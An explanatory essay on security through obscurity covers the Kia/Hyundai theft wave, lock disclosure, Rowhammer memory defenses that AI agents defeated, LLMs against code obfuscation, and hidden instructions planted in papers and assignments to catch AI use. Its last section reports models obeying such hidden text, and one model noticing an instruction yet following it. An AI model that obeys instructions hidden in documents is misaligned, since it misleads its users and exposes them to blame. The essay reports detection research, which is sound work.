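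The weakness in some Kias and Hyundais was public, since anyone who looked could find it, but it was not yet widely known, because most of the people who might use it had not heard of it. Some of the vulnerable models dated from 2011, yet until 2020 insurers received about as many theft claims for Kias and Hyundais as for other cars. Obscurity seems to have protected the cars for most of a decade.

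That began to change in 2021, when teenagers in Milwaukee who called themselves the Kia Boys started filming themselves stealing the cars. In June 2022, their short videos, which showed the method, suddenly became popular across the country.

### Theft claims before and after the videos

The Highway Loss Data Institute measures theft in claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years (one car insured for a year, or two cars for six months each, is one vehicle year). Its later bulletin, *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), covers cars from model years 2011 to 2022. For all makes together, the rate averaged less than three from 2019 to 2024 and hardly changed. The rate for Hyundais and Kias began to climb in mid-2020 and did not start falling until July 2023. Among the cars that the two makers identified as most at risk, it passed 37 in some months, more than twelve times the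 average for all makes. By December 2024 it had fallen to about 11 for those Hyundais and 10 for those Kias, still well above the average for all makes.

Police figures show a similar pattern. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025) gives the two makes' share of vehicles stolen in Saint Paul each year. The Truth About Cars' *Car Thefts Dropped 23 Percent with Hyundai Elantra Most Stolen* gives their national share from 2023, using data from the insurance industry's crime bureau.

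| Year | Kia and Hyundai share of thefts, Saint Paul | Kia and Hyundai share of thefts, United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.8% | – |
| 2021 | 5.0% | – |
| 2022 | 30.5% | – |
| 2023 | 33.5% | 21% |
| 2024 | 21.8% | 16% |
| 2025 | 22% | 14% |

Thieves in Minneapolis and Saint Paul stole a combined 384 of these cars in 2021 and 3,293 in 2022. Minnesota officials linked the 2022 thefts in Minneapolis alone to 265 motor accidents and five homicides.

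### How much of the rise came from the videos

The cars were no easier to steal in July 2022 than in May, which suggests that thefts jumped because more people had learned how. But car theft was rising in many places after the pandemic began, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. To separate the two causes, *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime* (Rollins, 2024) compares monthly thefts of Kias and Hyundais with thefts of other makes in 60 large cities. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changes all car theft equally, such as a shortage of police.

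Before June 2022, thefts of Kias and Hyundais moved in parallel with thefts of other makes. Over the next 15 months, they averaged about 7.5 times the level predicted from thefts of other makes. In a typical city, they rose from roughly 10 a month to 75. If the estimate is right, about 87% of the Kia and Hyundai thefts in those cities would not have happened without the videos, since 1 − 1/7.55 is 0.87. Google searches for "Kia boys" also jumped around June 1, a month before searches for Kia and Hyundai thefts did, so interest in the videos was not just a reaction to the thefts.

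Rollins then checked whether thefts rose more where people were more likely to have seen the videos. Facebook publishes an index of how many friendships link any two American counties, and Rollins used it to sort cities by their ties to Milwaukee. Thefts of the two makes rose to about 8.0 times their earlier level in cities with strong ties and 5.2 times in cities with weak ones. The gap remained after Rollins allowed for income, poverty, unemployment and earlier crime. An unrelated crime wave would be hard to square with this pattern.

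Rollins left Milwaukee, Denver and Los Angeles out of the 60 cities because thefts there had risen before the videos became popular, by more than 2,500% in Milwaukee. Rollins infers that thieves in these cities learned the method from one another. In Los Angeles, police records show that the two makes already accounted for 13% of car thefts in 2021 and 20% by August 2022, according to USAFacts. Their combined share from 2015 to 2019 was only about 3%, according to *Multi-Scale Spatio-Temporal Exploratory Analysis of Urban Vehicle Theft* (Jobanputra, Mohler and colleagues, 2026).

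### Knowledge or showing off

The figure of 87% covers all the effects of the videos, which taught people how to steal a Kia and also made doing so a way to get attention. A Milwaukee police captain told FOX6 that teenage thieves were "trying to one-up each other". Fortune (2023) used the term "performance crime" for offenses that people commit partly to post them.

Rollins could not observe anyone's motives, but arrests give some indication. In a larger sample of 825 police departments, arrests for car theft among people aged 18 to 25 rose 33% more in places with strong ties to Milwaukee than in places with weak ones. For minors the difference was 27%, for people aged 26 to 30 it was 13%, and for those aged 31 to 35 there was no clear difference. Violent and drug offenses did not rise with the thefts, so most of the new thieves were probably not stealing cars to commit other crimes. (Some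 stolen cars did turn up in robberies and shootings, but those crimes might have happened with other cars.)

Criminologists quoted by Fortune warned that arrests overstate teenagers' role, because inexperienced thieves are easier to catch. Rollins's comparison largely avoids this problem, because if teenagers are easier to catch everywhere, that can't explain why their arrests rose more in cities whose residents had friends in Milwaukee.

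Status alone cannot explain the rise, however. A teenager who wanted to show off could have stolen a car of any make, yet thefts of other makes rose only slightly. The videos showed beginners how to start these particular cars. Knowledge alone is not a sufficient explanation either, because thefts fell from mid-2023 while the method was as well known as ever. The most likely explanation is that most of these thefts required knowing the method, and that the wish for attention determined how many people used it. We cannot tell from the data how much of the 87% was due to each.

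### A repair that took years

In February 2023, eight months after the videos spread, the makers began offering a free software update. If the driver locks the doors with the key fob, an updated car starts only with a key in the ignition. Updated cars also get a window sticker to deter thieves.

The Highway Loss Data Institute compared cars with and without the update during 2023 and 2024, adjusting for model, state, driver's age and other differences. Updated cars had 46% fewer theft claims and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole car. They also had 50% more vandalism claims, possibly because thieves damaged them before discovering that they would not start. A defense deters only the thieves who notice it, and hidden trackers have the same problem.

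Owners were slow to take up the offer. At the end of 2023, 30% of eligible Hyundais and 28% of eligible Kias had the update, according to IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024). A year later the shares were 41% and 40%. The shares for cars still on the road are probably somewhat higher, because the count can include scrapped cars. Among Hyundais still insured in December 2024, the lowest share in any state was 42%.

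Theft claims for the eligible cars fell by about 70% between mid-2023 and December 2024, and the update's direct protection explains only part of that fall. If 40% of cars have the update and each of those suffers 46% fewer thefts, total thefts fall by 0.40 × 0.46, or about 18%. If 60% have it, the fall is still only about 28%. Claims for cars without the update fell too, and the institute suggests that the update and greater awareness may have discouraged thieves from trying either kind. If so, each updated car also helped protect other cars. But claims for both kinds would also have fallen if these thefts were a fad that was already fading.

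Defenders could not keep up for the first year or two, much like those in the invented city of bicycle thieves. The videos multiplied thefts several times within eight months, while the update directly cut them by less than a fifth in nearly two years.

### Who paid for the missing part

Lawsuits eventually pushed the makers to do more. One settlement with owners covered more than 9 million vehicles. Insurance Journal (2023) reported its value as $200 million, of which up to $145 million would go to drivers, or about $16 per vehicle. *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement* (Clough, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the deal in January 2026, rejecting a complaint that it shortchanged owners whose cars had not been stolen.

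In December 2025 the makers also settled with 35 attorneys general. The states alleged that thieves could get around the software update and often did. The makers agreed to offer a free metal ignition guard for every affected car, including those that already had the update, and to put immobilizers in all future cars sold in the United States. They estimated that fitting the guards could cost more than $500 million. Owners have one year from the date of their notice to claim a guard.

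Other cases continue. An appeals court let cities in Ohio and Wisconsin pursue negligence claims against Kia and Hyundai (Bloomberg Law, *Kia, Hyundai Must Continue Defending Cities’ Negligence Claims*, 2025). In September 2026, a federal appeals court revived another large part of the litigation (Leong, *Kia And Hyundai's Theft Mess Could Turn Into A $1B Legal Pileup*, 2026).

Supporters of full disclosure say publicity forces makers to repair their products, and here it did. The insurers' institute had been publishing evidence since 1996 that immobilizers reduce theft losses, but the two makers offered no repair until the thefts became a national scandal. By then there had been tens of thousands of extra thefts in the 60 cities Rollins studied. A quieter campaign by regulators or insurers might have led to the same repair with fewer thefts, although years of published evidence had failed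 to produce one.

The remaining cars may stay vulnerable for a long time. An August 2026 study of Los Angeles predicts that yearly thefts of the affected Hyundai Sonatas there will not drop below 100 until 2039 or below 10 until 2042 (Clark, 2026, *Researchers Say 'Kia Boys' Crime Spree Could Last Into The 2040s*). The researchers based this partly on older Honda Civics and Toyota Camrys, which thieves kept targeting for years after newer versions had immobilizers. As the vulnerable cars age, they are also likely to pass to poorer owners. Poorer parts of Los Angeles already have more car theft. Jobanputra and colleagues found that neighborhoods with 10% higher median income had about 10.6% fewer thefts, after accounting for population, area and number of vehicles.

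### Two quarrels over locks

Alfred Hobbs, the locksmith who said that rogues already knew more than anyone could teach them, came to London for the Great Exhibition of 1851 partly to promote an American firm's lock. He opened a Chubb "detector" lock, which was supposed to jam if anyone tried to pick it, in about 25 minutes. He then tried a lock in the window of the Bramah company's shop, which had a standing offer of 200 guineas for anyone who could open it. He won the money after about 51 hours of work over 16 days.

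The best-known defense of publishing the weaknesses of locks is in an 1853 treatise that the science writer Charles Tomlinson edited from Hobbs's material. According to the treatise, silence would only keep honest people ignorant of what rogues already knew, while spreading the knowledge would "give fair play to those who might suffer by ignorance". The treatise compares this to a then-recent scandal over adulterated milk. Some people had feared that describing the fraud would teach others to commit it, but the milkmen already knew all about it, and only their customers learned anything.

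The comparison works because hardly anyone but a milkman has the chance to adulterate other people's milk, and milkmen already understood the fraud. The argument is weaker when the possible offenders include people outside the trade.

The second dispute began in January 2003, when Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Labs, released *Rights Amplification in Master-Keyed Mechanical Locks*. In many offices and dormitories, each ordinary key opens one door and a master key opens them all. Blaze showed that a person with one ordinary key and access to its lock could make the master key without special skill or doing anything that looked suspicious.

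Locksmiths objected that the trade had known about this weakness for years, and that Blaze was irresponsible to publish it. Both objections can hold only if few people outside the trade knew. Blaze replied that this was the problem, because customers had kept buying master-keyed systems without hearing of the risk. The people best placed to use the weakness were tenants, students and employees who already had a key, and locksmiths' knowledge of it is little evidence that these people knew too.

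### Testing "thieves already know"

When the videos spread the car-theft method to cities where it was not yet common, thefts rose more than sevenfold. If thieves there had already known the method, the videos should have changed little. Most of the people who then stole these cars had not known it before. There are no figures from either dispute over locks that could show whether publicity had a similar effect.

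Professional thieves may already have known the method. Before June 2022 the median age of people arrested for car theft was 31, and the videos had no clear effect on arrests of people aged 31 to 35. That could be because experienced thieves already knew the method, or because they had no use for inexpensive cars.

The help-the-attacker effect therefore has to include people who were not attackers until they learned how. A lock maker who considers only what working burglars already know will underestimate the effect.

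What people still need after learning about a weakness also matters. Someone who read that Hobbs had opened the Bramah lock still could not open one, because doing so took rare skill and many hours. Blaze's readers needed no special skill, but they needed a key to the building. A teenager who had watched the videos needed little more than access to a parked car.

Defenders could also respond more easily to the lock weakness than to the car weakness. One building manager who read about Blaze's paper could protect everyone behind the most sensitive doors by taking those doors off the master key. Millions of car owners each had to act, and most had not by the end of 2024. Publication was easier to justify for master-keyed locks than for the cars, even though each weakness was already known to some people and neither had a cheap general repair.

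### A private answer and a viral video

An assistant explains a method only to someone who asks. The videos reached teenagers who had never looked for a way to steal a car, because social media platforms promote whatever holds people's attention. A private answer also has no audience, so it does little to raise the status of using the method. If an assistant had explained the method to people who asked in 2021, it would probably have caused far fewer thefts than the videos did. This is an inference, because Rollins measured the effect of videos, not assistants.

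The early thefts in Milwaukee are a reason not to rely on it too heavily. They multiplied before the videos were popular anywhere else, apparently because people told one another. Someone who gets an answer from an assistant can also tell others, or film the result.

The videos were public, so defenders knew about them and Hyundai could ask TikTok to remove them, although Fortune reported that new ones kept appearing and set off further waves of thefts. Defenders would not know about an answer that an assistant gave in private. The extra vandalism claims also suggest that many attempts on updated cars fail, and an assistant might help a thief work out why.

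An assistant's answer can do the most damage while a method is public but not widely known. In 2021, the forum threads were useful only to a would-be thief who already knew to search for Kias. With a present-day assistant, someone who didn't know that could have asked which cars were easiest to steal and how. Now that the videos have circulated for years, repeating the original method would add little. Explaining how to get around the software update could do more harm, because fewer people are likely to know how and about 2.6 million cars had the update by the end of 2024.

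Owners can protect themselves without learning how either method works. An assistant can tell them whether their car is one of the 2011–2022 models that lack an immobilizer, and that the update works only if they lock the doors with the fob. It should also mention the free ignition guard promptly. The makers planned to send the notices in early 2026, so the offer will run out for many owners in early 2027.

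## Memory chips: secret designs examined by AI agents

The teenagers who stole Kias learned the method from other people, so the cars were fairly safe while few people knew it. A defense loses this safety if attackers can find its weakness on their own. AI agents, which are language models that can run programs, read the results and try again, may let many more people do this. The most direct test so far concerns computer memory, whose makers keep their defenses against an attack called Rowhammer secret.

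A computer's main memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading a row slightly disturbs the charges in the rows beside it. If a program reads one row often enough, it can flip a bit in a neighboring row, even if it isn't allowed to access that row. Attackers can use these flips to reach other people's data or gain more control of a computer, as Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* explains.

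The charges also leak away on their own, so the memory restores each row regularly, every 32 milliseconds in the current generation, DDR5. This refresh also undoes the disturbance, so an attack must succeed between two refreshes. According to *From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026), that leaves time for about 620,000 reads in one section of a chip. In 2014, flipping a bit took about 140,000 reads of a single row. By 2020, 4,800 reads of each of the two rows on either side of the target could be enough.

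### Two secrets inside the chip

Makers responded by adding circuits that detect rows with unusually many reads and refresh their neighbors early. The circuits have room to track only some rows, so someone who knows how the circuits select them can concentrate reads on the others. Makers keep the selection method secret. They also hide which rows lie side by side, which row numbers do not reveal because consecutively numbered rows may be several rows apart. Both are secrets of the kind Kerckhoffs warned against, because every chip of the same design shares them.

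Hiding the selection method gives some protection against attackers. Makers hide the layout for commercial reasons, according to *The Price of Secrecy*, a 2022 paper by three Microsoft researchers, Saroiu, Wolman and Cojocar. Makers fear that competitors would learn from the layout and that customers would use it to rank makers' chips against each other. The researchers reply that competitors can already get the layout, because anyone can recover it with a testing device that costs several thousand dollars. They also see no evidence that customers choose memory by the technical data makers already publish. Microsoft buys a great deal of memory and would benefit from openness, but its interest doesn't change the price of the testing device.

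Researchers have broken two generations of the secret protections. Loughlin, Saroiu and colleagues note in *Stop! Hammer time* that makers claimed to prevent Rowhammer but revealed little about how, and that others then got past the protections. Some of these attackers succeeded without ever learning the design. Taneja and Qureshi describe two programs, TRRespass and Blacksmith, that tried one pattern of reads after another until bits flipped.

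DDR5 chips resisted Rowhammer attacks better until Meyer, Jattke and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Phoenix* how the newer protection operates. It has far fewer blind spots, and an attack must precisely track thousands of refreshes to use them, but theirs succeeded. Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* reports that the attack had a 73% chance of extracting login keys from another virtual machine on the same server.

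Secrecy did make this work slow and expensive. Kaveh Razavi of ETH Zurich, one of the researchers behind Phoenix, described "painstaking reverse engineering" in the abstract of a TU Graz talk, *Rowhammer bit flips a decade later* (2026). Razavi judged that DRAM was as insecure as it had been ten years earlier, and that independent analysis was becoming too expensive for universities.

Hidden details can also stop a ready-made attack. *Flippyram*, a large study of how common the problem is, found that fully automated attacks worked on 12.5% of systems. Half of the data sets without bit flips came from attempts that failed while the software was still working out how the computer assigns addresses to its memory. More reliable tools for that step could double the number of vulnerable systems.

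### What secrecy costs honest defenders

Cloud companies do not fully trust the chips' own protection and would like to add their own. The natural place for it is the memory controller, a circuit outside the chip that sends it commands and can count how often each row is read. *The Price of Secrecy* describes what goes wrong when the controller's designers do not have the chip's layout.

A controller without access to a chip's layout cannot refresh the neighbors of a busy row itself, so it can only report the row and have the chip refresh them. But refreshing a row disturbs the rows next to it, just as reading does, and the controller cannot count these extra disturbances. An attacker can deliberately trigger the defense's refreshes and use the disturbances they cause as an attack.

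Saroiu and colleagues calculated that about 500 uncounted refreshes could build up in one 32-millisecond interval in chips whose bits flip after 10,000 reads, and nearly 5,000 in chips whose bits flip after 1,000. On these figures, uncounted refreshes alone could flip bits only in the more fragile chips. Taneja and Qureshi report that the industry does not expect chips to become that fragile, so the danger may be smaller than it seemed in 2022.

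Wasted work is a more immediate problem. Suppose that a bit flips once the rows beside it have received 10,000 reads in total. If two rows are busy, the controller cannot determine whether they are far apart or on either side of the same row, where 5,000 reads of each would be enough to flip a bit. It therefore has to step in at 5,000 reads every time, half the number that most cases require. The chip must also refresh more distant rows far more often than they need, and Saroiu and colleagues show that obvious ways to reduce this work would open new gaps.

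An attacker can use a cheap device to recover the layout of one target. It is harder for defenders to rely on such a device, because a controller has to work with every kind of memory that someone might install, including chips whose makers have moved faulty rows elsewhere. Publishing the layout would therefore teach attackers little and help defenders considerably, which puts it in the corner of Swire's table where publication is right. Semiconductor Engineering's *DRAM’s Whac‑A‑Mole Security Crisis* reports no indication that makers will publish it.

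### Seven weak defenses and three levels of knowledge

In June 2026 a Microsoft group that included two of the same researchers published a direct test of whether secrecy still slows attackers. In *AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses*, Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues (2026) set AI agents against seven "underprovisioned" defenses, meaning ones with too little capacity to handle every pattern of reads an attacker might use. The agents had full, partial or no knowledge of the designs.

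The AI agents had to find sequences of memory accesses that would flip bits, trigger as many protective refreshes as possible, or make the memory controller stall for as long as possible. The last two goals were meant to slow the computer down, which is a real form of attack because every protective refresh takes time from legitimate work. Taneja and Qureshi put the delay at about a quarter of a microsecond for between 8 and 32 sections of memory at once.

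The agents reached these goals no matter how little information they had. Saroiu and colleagues conclude that nobody should count a secret design as a layer of defense.

This fits Park and Park's model, because an agent that needs no documents or expert lowers the cost that keeps attackers away from closed systems. Secrecy could still help if agents needed many more attempts without the design. But anyone can buy a memory chip and leave a search running unattended, so the extra attempts would take more computing time without alerting anybody.

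### Would strong defenses hold?

The choice of weak defenses is less of a limitation than it appears, because a defense that stops every possible pattern has no weakness for secrecy to hide. Where some patterns do succeed, how much secrecy matters depends on how rare they are.

Suppose an agent can test one pattern a second. If one pattern in a thousand defeats the defense, blind guessing takes about 17 minutes on average, and hiding the design is nearly useless. If only one in a billion works, blind guessing takes about 32 years. Hiding the design is then valuable, because someone who knew it might be able to rule out nearly all the failures in advance and finish in 17 minutes.

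The newer DDR5 protection is closer to the one-in-a-billion case than the seven weak defenses are. People overcame it by studying how the chips responded and inferring the design, which is more efficient than guessing. An agent might learn to do the same, but success against seven weak defenses does not prove that it can. The Microsoft result therefore justifies giving up on secrecy for weak designs. For designs with very few blind spots, it is better treated as a warning that secrecy, which used to take experts years to overcome, will probably protect them for less time.

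A sounder approach is a defense whose design can be public. One long-known method refreshes the neighboring rows after randomly chosen reads. Suppose a bit flips after 3,000 reads of each of the two rows beside it, and each read has a 1 in 150 chance of triggering a refresh, the rate that Taneja and Qureshi use. An attack succeeds only if none of the 6,000 reads triggers a refresh. The chance of that is (149/150)⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in a billion billion. An attacker who knows every detail of the method, including the 1 in 150 rate, still cannot improve those odds. Only the random numbers, which act as a constantly changing key, have to stay secret.

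Random refreshes slow the computer even when nobody is attacking it. Another option is Per-Row Activation Counting, or PRAC, an optional part of the public DDR5 specification that counts how often each row is read. Taneja and Qureshi estimate that it slows ordinary programs by about 8.4% on average. Intel's *Rowhammer* says that openness became critical for building confidence in PRAC, and the specification includes an optional test mode for checking that the counting works.

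A public specification lets outsiders look for mistakes systematically, though it does not guarantee that every design based on it is secure. In *AutoPRAC*, Qu and Saileshwar (2026) used model checkers, programs that work through the states a design can reach, to automate the search for attacks on PRAC designs. This kind of checking requires a description of the design, so secrecy prevents honest researchers from doing it, while attackers can still experiment on the chip.

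### Disguised code and encrypted code

Programmers also disguise software, which is called obfuscation. They may give a program's parts meaningless names, add useless instructions or rearrange the order of steps. Companies do this to protect their inventions, and criminals do it to get malicious programs past security staff. Unlike encryption, which is supposed to depend on a key, obfuscation depends on a method.

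*Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador, May 2026) compares how well language models cope with different ways of disguising code. The researchers put an internet address in each of 336 harmless JavaScript programs and concealed it at 12 levels of increasing difficulty. They then asked models from five companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whether an address was present and what it was. The models did well against light disguises such as renamed variables and simple encodings, but much worse once the address was encrypted.

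Morales and colleagues deliberately left the decryption key and instructions in each encrypted program, as careless developers and malware writers sometimes do. The models had everything they needed to decrypt the secret but failed to carry out the steps, so the result doesn't show that encryption kept it safe. This failure may not last, because an agent that can run code could follow the instructions. With properly used encryption, the key would be stored elsewhere, and even a perfect reader of code could not decrypt the secret from the program alone.

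In *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models and two coding agents on programs with known flaws, disguised in 19 ways. Disguise often made the flaws harder to find, but sometimes made them easier to find by removing misleading names and comments. The disguises that hid flaws best rewrote the program for a specially made interpreter or mixed programming languages. The agents found more flaws than the models alone, though disguise affected them too. Morales and colleagues note that Google already undoes disguises on a large scale with CASCADE, a system that combines its Gemini model with conventional program analysis.

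### When the design is public

Public designs have weaknesses too, and agents can search them just as readily as secret ones, but more people can examine a public design, and they can start earlier. HAWK is a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Such schemes prove who wrote a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard, so its design was public, and experts had examined it for two years. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. According to PostQuantum.com, HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

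Nobody was relying on HAWK yet, so the discovery harmed no users. But two years of public review had missed the weakness, and a hostile finder could have kept quiet about it until the scheme was in use. Publishing the scheme let honest reviewers find the weakness first.

Openness is harder when the product is already in use. Microsoft built a Rowhammer defense called Sigries into its Azure Cobalt 200 processor and described the design in a research paper. Sigries keeps a short list of busy rows and switches to random refreshes when the list is too short. Taneja and Qureshi found that one of the switches between these modes, which the designers had considered always safe, leaves a gap. They estimate that an attack could succeed in about one second, compared with 13 years if the processor always used random refreshes.

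Those figures depend on guesses about the settings, which Microsoft has not published, and Taneja and Qureshi did not try the attack on a real machine. They first wrote to the Sigries team on July 8, 2026, and published their analysis the following month, sooner than the 90 days customary for software. The analysis gives attackers a hint about servers in use, but it also gives defenders two replacement designs that need less storage. Taneja and Qureshi thanked the team for opening its work to outside analysis. Microsoft's own agent study gives reason to doubt that the unpublished settings will protect those servers for long.

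Memory chips cannot be withdrawn like a signature scheme that nobody has adopted. Taneja and Qureshi note that large cloud companies have recently begun reusing memory modules from retired servers, so today's vulnerable DDR5 modules may remain in use for more than a decade. The argument for publishing before a design goes into production is therefore much stronger for hardware than for software that its maker can update overnight.

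### What an assistant's silence can still protect

An assistant that refuses to explain a chip's secret protection withholds little from someone who can use an AI agent to examine the chip. It would be pointless for a model to refuse to explain the protection but agree to work as the agent that looks for it. The developer has to decide what work the model will do and for whom, as well as which facts it will repeat.

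Refusing to do the work can still prevent some attacks. Many would-be attackers have neither a test machine nor the patience to correct a failing search, and the *Flippyram* results show that automated attacks often fail before they reach the memory itself. An assistant should not repair such an attack for a stranger, especially if the attack targets servers that many customers share. As agents become cheaper and more widely available, this protection will shrink, first for the weakest designs.

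Keeping quiet about a secret can protect it for longer if an agent cannot find it by practicing on a copy of the system. No amount of work on a purchased memory chip will reveal a well-chosen password, the next output of a good random number generator, or the position of a hidden camera in a particular building.

Refusals also hinder defense. Razavi complained that outside analysis had become too expensive for universities. Agents could make it affordable again. An assistant can help a researcher study a published design in simulation, check a proposed defense for gaps or write a report to a chip maker. It can also give anyone who runs a server useful advice without teaching them an attack. According to Kaspersky's *Phoenix*, more frequent refreshes make such attacks considerably harder but use more power and produce more heat, while error-correcting memory complicates the attacks without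 ruling them out. Buyers can ask whether new memory supports PRAC and whether anyone outside the company has examined the design.

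## Hidden instructions that catch undeclared AI use

Some teachers and conference organizers now try to catch undeclared AI use by hiding instructions in documents. People do not see this text, but a language model reads it and may obey it. If someone gives the document to an assistant and submits the answer without checking it, the answer may contain a word or phrase that shows an assistant wrote it. The trap works only if the user doesn't know about the text and the assistant follows it without comment, so a developer who decides how assistants should treat such text also decides whether the trap works.

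### How a conference marked its papers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used this method in 2026 to check its peer reviews, the reports in which researchers judge one another's papers. Researchers disagreed about using AI in reviewing, so ICML set two policies. Policy A banned language models at every stage, except for inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use language models to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper. The organizers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

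The organizers describe the trap in a blog post, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. It worked as follows:

1. The organizers made a list of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each submitted paper, they drew two phrases at random.
3. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF file, invisible to a human reader, that told a language model to include both phrases in its review.
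4. When the reviews arrived, they looked for each paper's phrases in the reviews written under Policy A.
5. A person checked every match, partly to clear reviewers who had only mentioned finding the hidden text.

The organizers found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. They deleted these reviews and dismissed 51 of the reviewers because more than half of their reviews had matched. Of the 506, 398 were "reciprocal" reviewers, who review other people's papers in return for having their own considered. ICML rejected the 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions. Any coauthors lost their paper too, whether or not they knew how the reviewer had written the reviews.

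A match shows only that the reviewer used a language model at some point while writing the review. The organizers say they did not judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

### Why a chance match is so unlikely

A list of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion different pairs (170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2), so the chance of drawing any particular pair is less than one in ten billion. An honest review will contain a few of these phrases by accident. If it contains five, they make ten pairs, and the chance that the organizers drew one of those pairs for that paper is about 1 in 1.4 billion.

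The chance of a false match grows with the number of reviews. ICML received roughly 80,000, an estimate based on 795 being about 1% of the total. If people had written all of these without AI, and each contained five phrases from the list, the chance of at least one false match would be about 0.00006. The organizers' figure for the Policy A reviews is 0.0001.

The method comes from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. They wanted to avoid a problem with software that looks for an AI-like style, which may repeatedly accuse the same person because they naturally write that way. Drawing a phrase at random from a list avoids this because the draw doesn't depend on the reviewer. If a review contains *m* of the *N* phrases on the list, the chance that the organizers drew one of them is *m*/*N*, however the reviewer writes.

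Rao and colleagues tested this on 10,022 reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In one version of the trap, the planted phrase was an invented citation, one of 109,989 possible combinations of a common surname and a year. The old reviews contained about 320 such citations by coincidence, so the chance of falsely accusing even one reviewer was at most 320/109,989, or about 0.3%. To bring it below 0.1%, the researchers stopped counting 22 of the citations. They had also mixed in 100 marked reviews written by AI. The stricter test still flagged 92 of these and none of the human-written reviews.

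Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic added a false citation to the review 98.6% of the time on average when the instruction to do so was in white text on a white page. When Rao and colleagues had a second model reword the review, the citation remained at least 94% of the time. ICML's organizers ran their own tests shortly before the submission deadline and found that most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time.

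### A trap that people could have read about

According to Agarwal and colleagues, the trap was not hard to get around, especially for someone who knew about it, and it was publicly known for almost the entire review period. It still caught hundreds of machine learning researchers.

One likely reason is that the trap, like the method for stealing Kias before the videos, was public but not widely known. To avoid it, a reviewer had to hear of it, realize that it applied to the paper at hand, and act on that. The organizers say it may catch only the most careless reviewers, who give the PDF to a model and copy out the answer. Someone in that much of a hurry is unlikely to search the file for hidden text or wonder about two odd phrases in the result.

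Reviewers also could not learn from experience, because the trap, like Swire's hidden camera, gave no sign that it had caught anyone until the organizers acted. Most of those it caught were therefore in effect making a first-time attack.

Asking an assistant to check for hidden instructions would not have reliably exposed them either. Rao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 marked papers and asked whether they contained hidden text that would affect a review. It detected the instruction in 19% of cases when the planted phrase was a citation, 9% when it was a technical term and 3% when it was a set of opening words. Sometimes it pointed out the instruction but still followed it when asked for a review. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may detect more.

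Unlike a secret key, the two phrases had to be in the file that the organizers sent to the reviewer, so anyone who knew the method could look for them. The organizers drew the phrases at random, with a different pair for each paper, which protects honest reviewers from being flagged by coincidence. But catching the others depends on them not knowing the method, so the 795 reviews are a minimum. If models obeyed 80% of the time, about 1,000 reviews came more or less straight from a model, and nobody knows how many more reviewers rewrote the answer or removed the phrases.

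### Traps in the classroom

Teachers have used simpler versions. The historian Will Teague asked first-year students to write about a book on a planned rebellion by enslaved people in Virginia in 1800, and hid an instruction in the assignment to write the essay "from a Marxist perspective". Teague reports in *I Set A Trap To Catch My Students Cheating With AI* that this identified 33 of 122 papers. When he told the class and offered everyone a chance to confess, another 14 students did. The trap therefore missed at least 14 students who used AI, about 30% of the 47 identified in total.

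Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, set a midterm question about the Industrial Revolution and hid an instruction in white text to include the word "Madagascar" in a way that made no sense. By Gibson's account, 32 of 35 students in two classes included the word and failed that part of the exam. TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026) quotes a sentence from one answer, "Madagascar floats sideways through the afternoon." The Daily Dot's *Madagascar Has Nothing to Do With the Industrial Revolution* (2026) notes that the site could not independently verify the numbers.

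A third teacher, John Paul Tassoni of Miami University in Ohio, allowed students to use AI if they added a note explaining how. None of the 20 papers handed in for one assignment included a note. In *Bringing the Inter- Back to Inter- Work in the Age of AI* (2025), Tassoni admits to hiding text in the guidelines that called for the words "conflate" and "demeanor" in particular sections. Twelve papers contained one word or the other, and eight contained both, in the specified sections.

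None of these teachers drew a phrase at random for each student, so none of them could calculate the chance of a false match as ICML did. That hardly matters for a nonsensical sentence about Madagascar, which nobody would write by accident, but it matters more for "conflate", an ordinary academic word, and for a Marxist perspective, which a history student might choose without help. Teague got better evidence by talking to the students. At least eight came to dispute the accusation, and none of them could explain what Marxism was or how it had got into the essay.

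### How an honest student can fall into the trap

Even for ICML, innocent people are more at risk of coming across the instruction and following it than of matching it by coincidence. The calculation assumes that people who write without AI never encounter the instruction, which is sometimes false. Screen readers, which read pages aloud for blind people, work from the text in a file and may read out white letters too. Tassoni warns that students who use text-to-speech programs might hear the instruction and think it was meant for them. A commenter quoted by the Daily Dot made a similar point about students who paste the question into a word processor and see an extra line.

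An assistant can also pass the hidden request on to a student. Tassoni had addressed the hidden text to AI with the words "If you are AI", but some students had asked an assistant to simplify the guidelines, and the simpler version could present the request as an ordinary requirement. Tassoni had to report every case to the university. The university learned at the hearings that some students had used AI only to understand the guidelines, find ideas or polish their writing, and had believed they had to use the two words. It did not hold all of them responsible.

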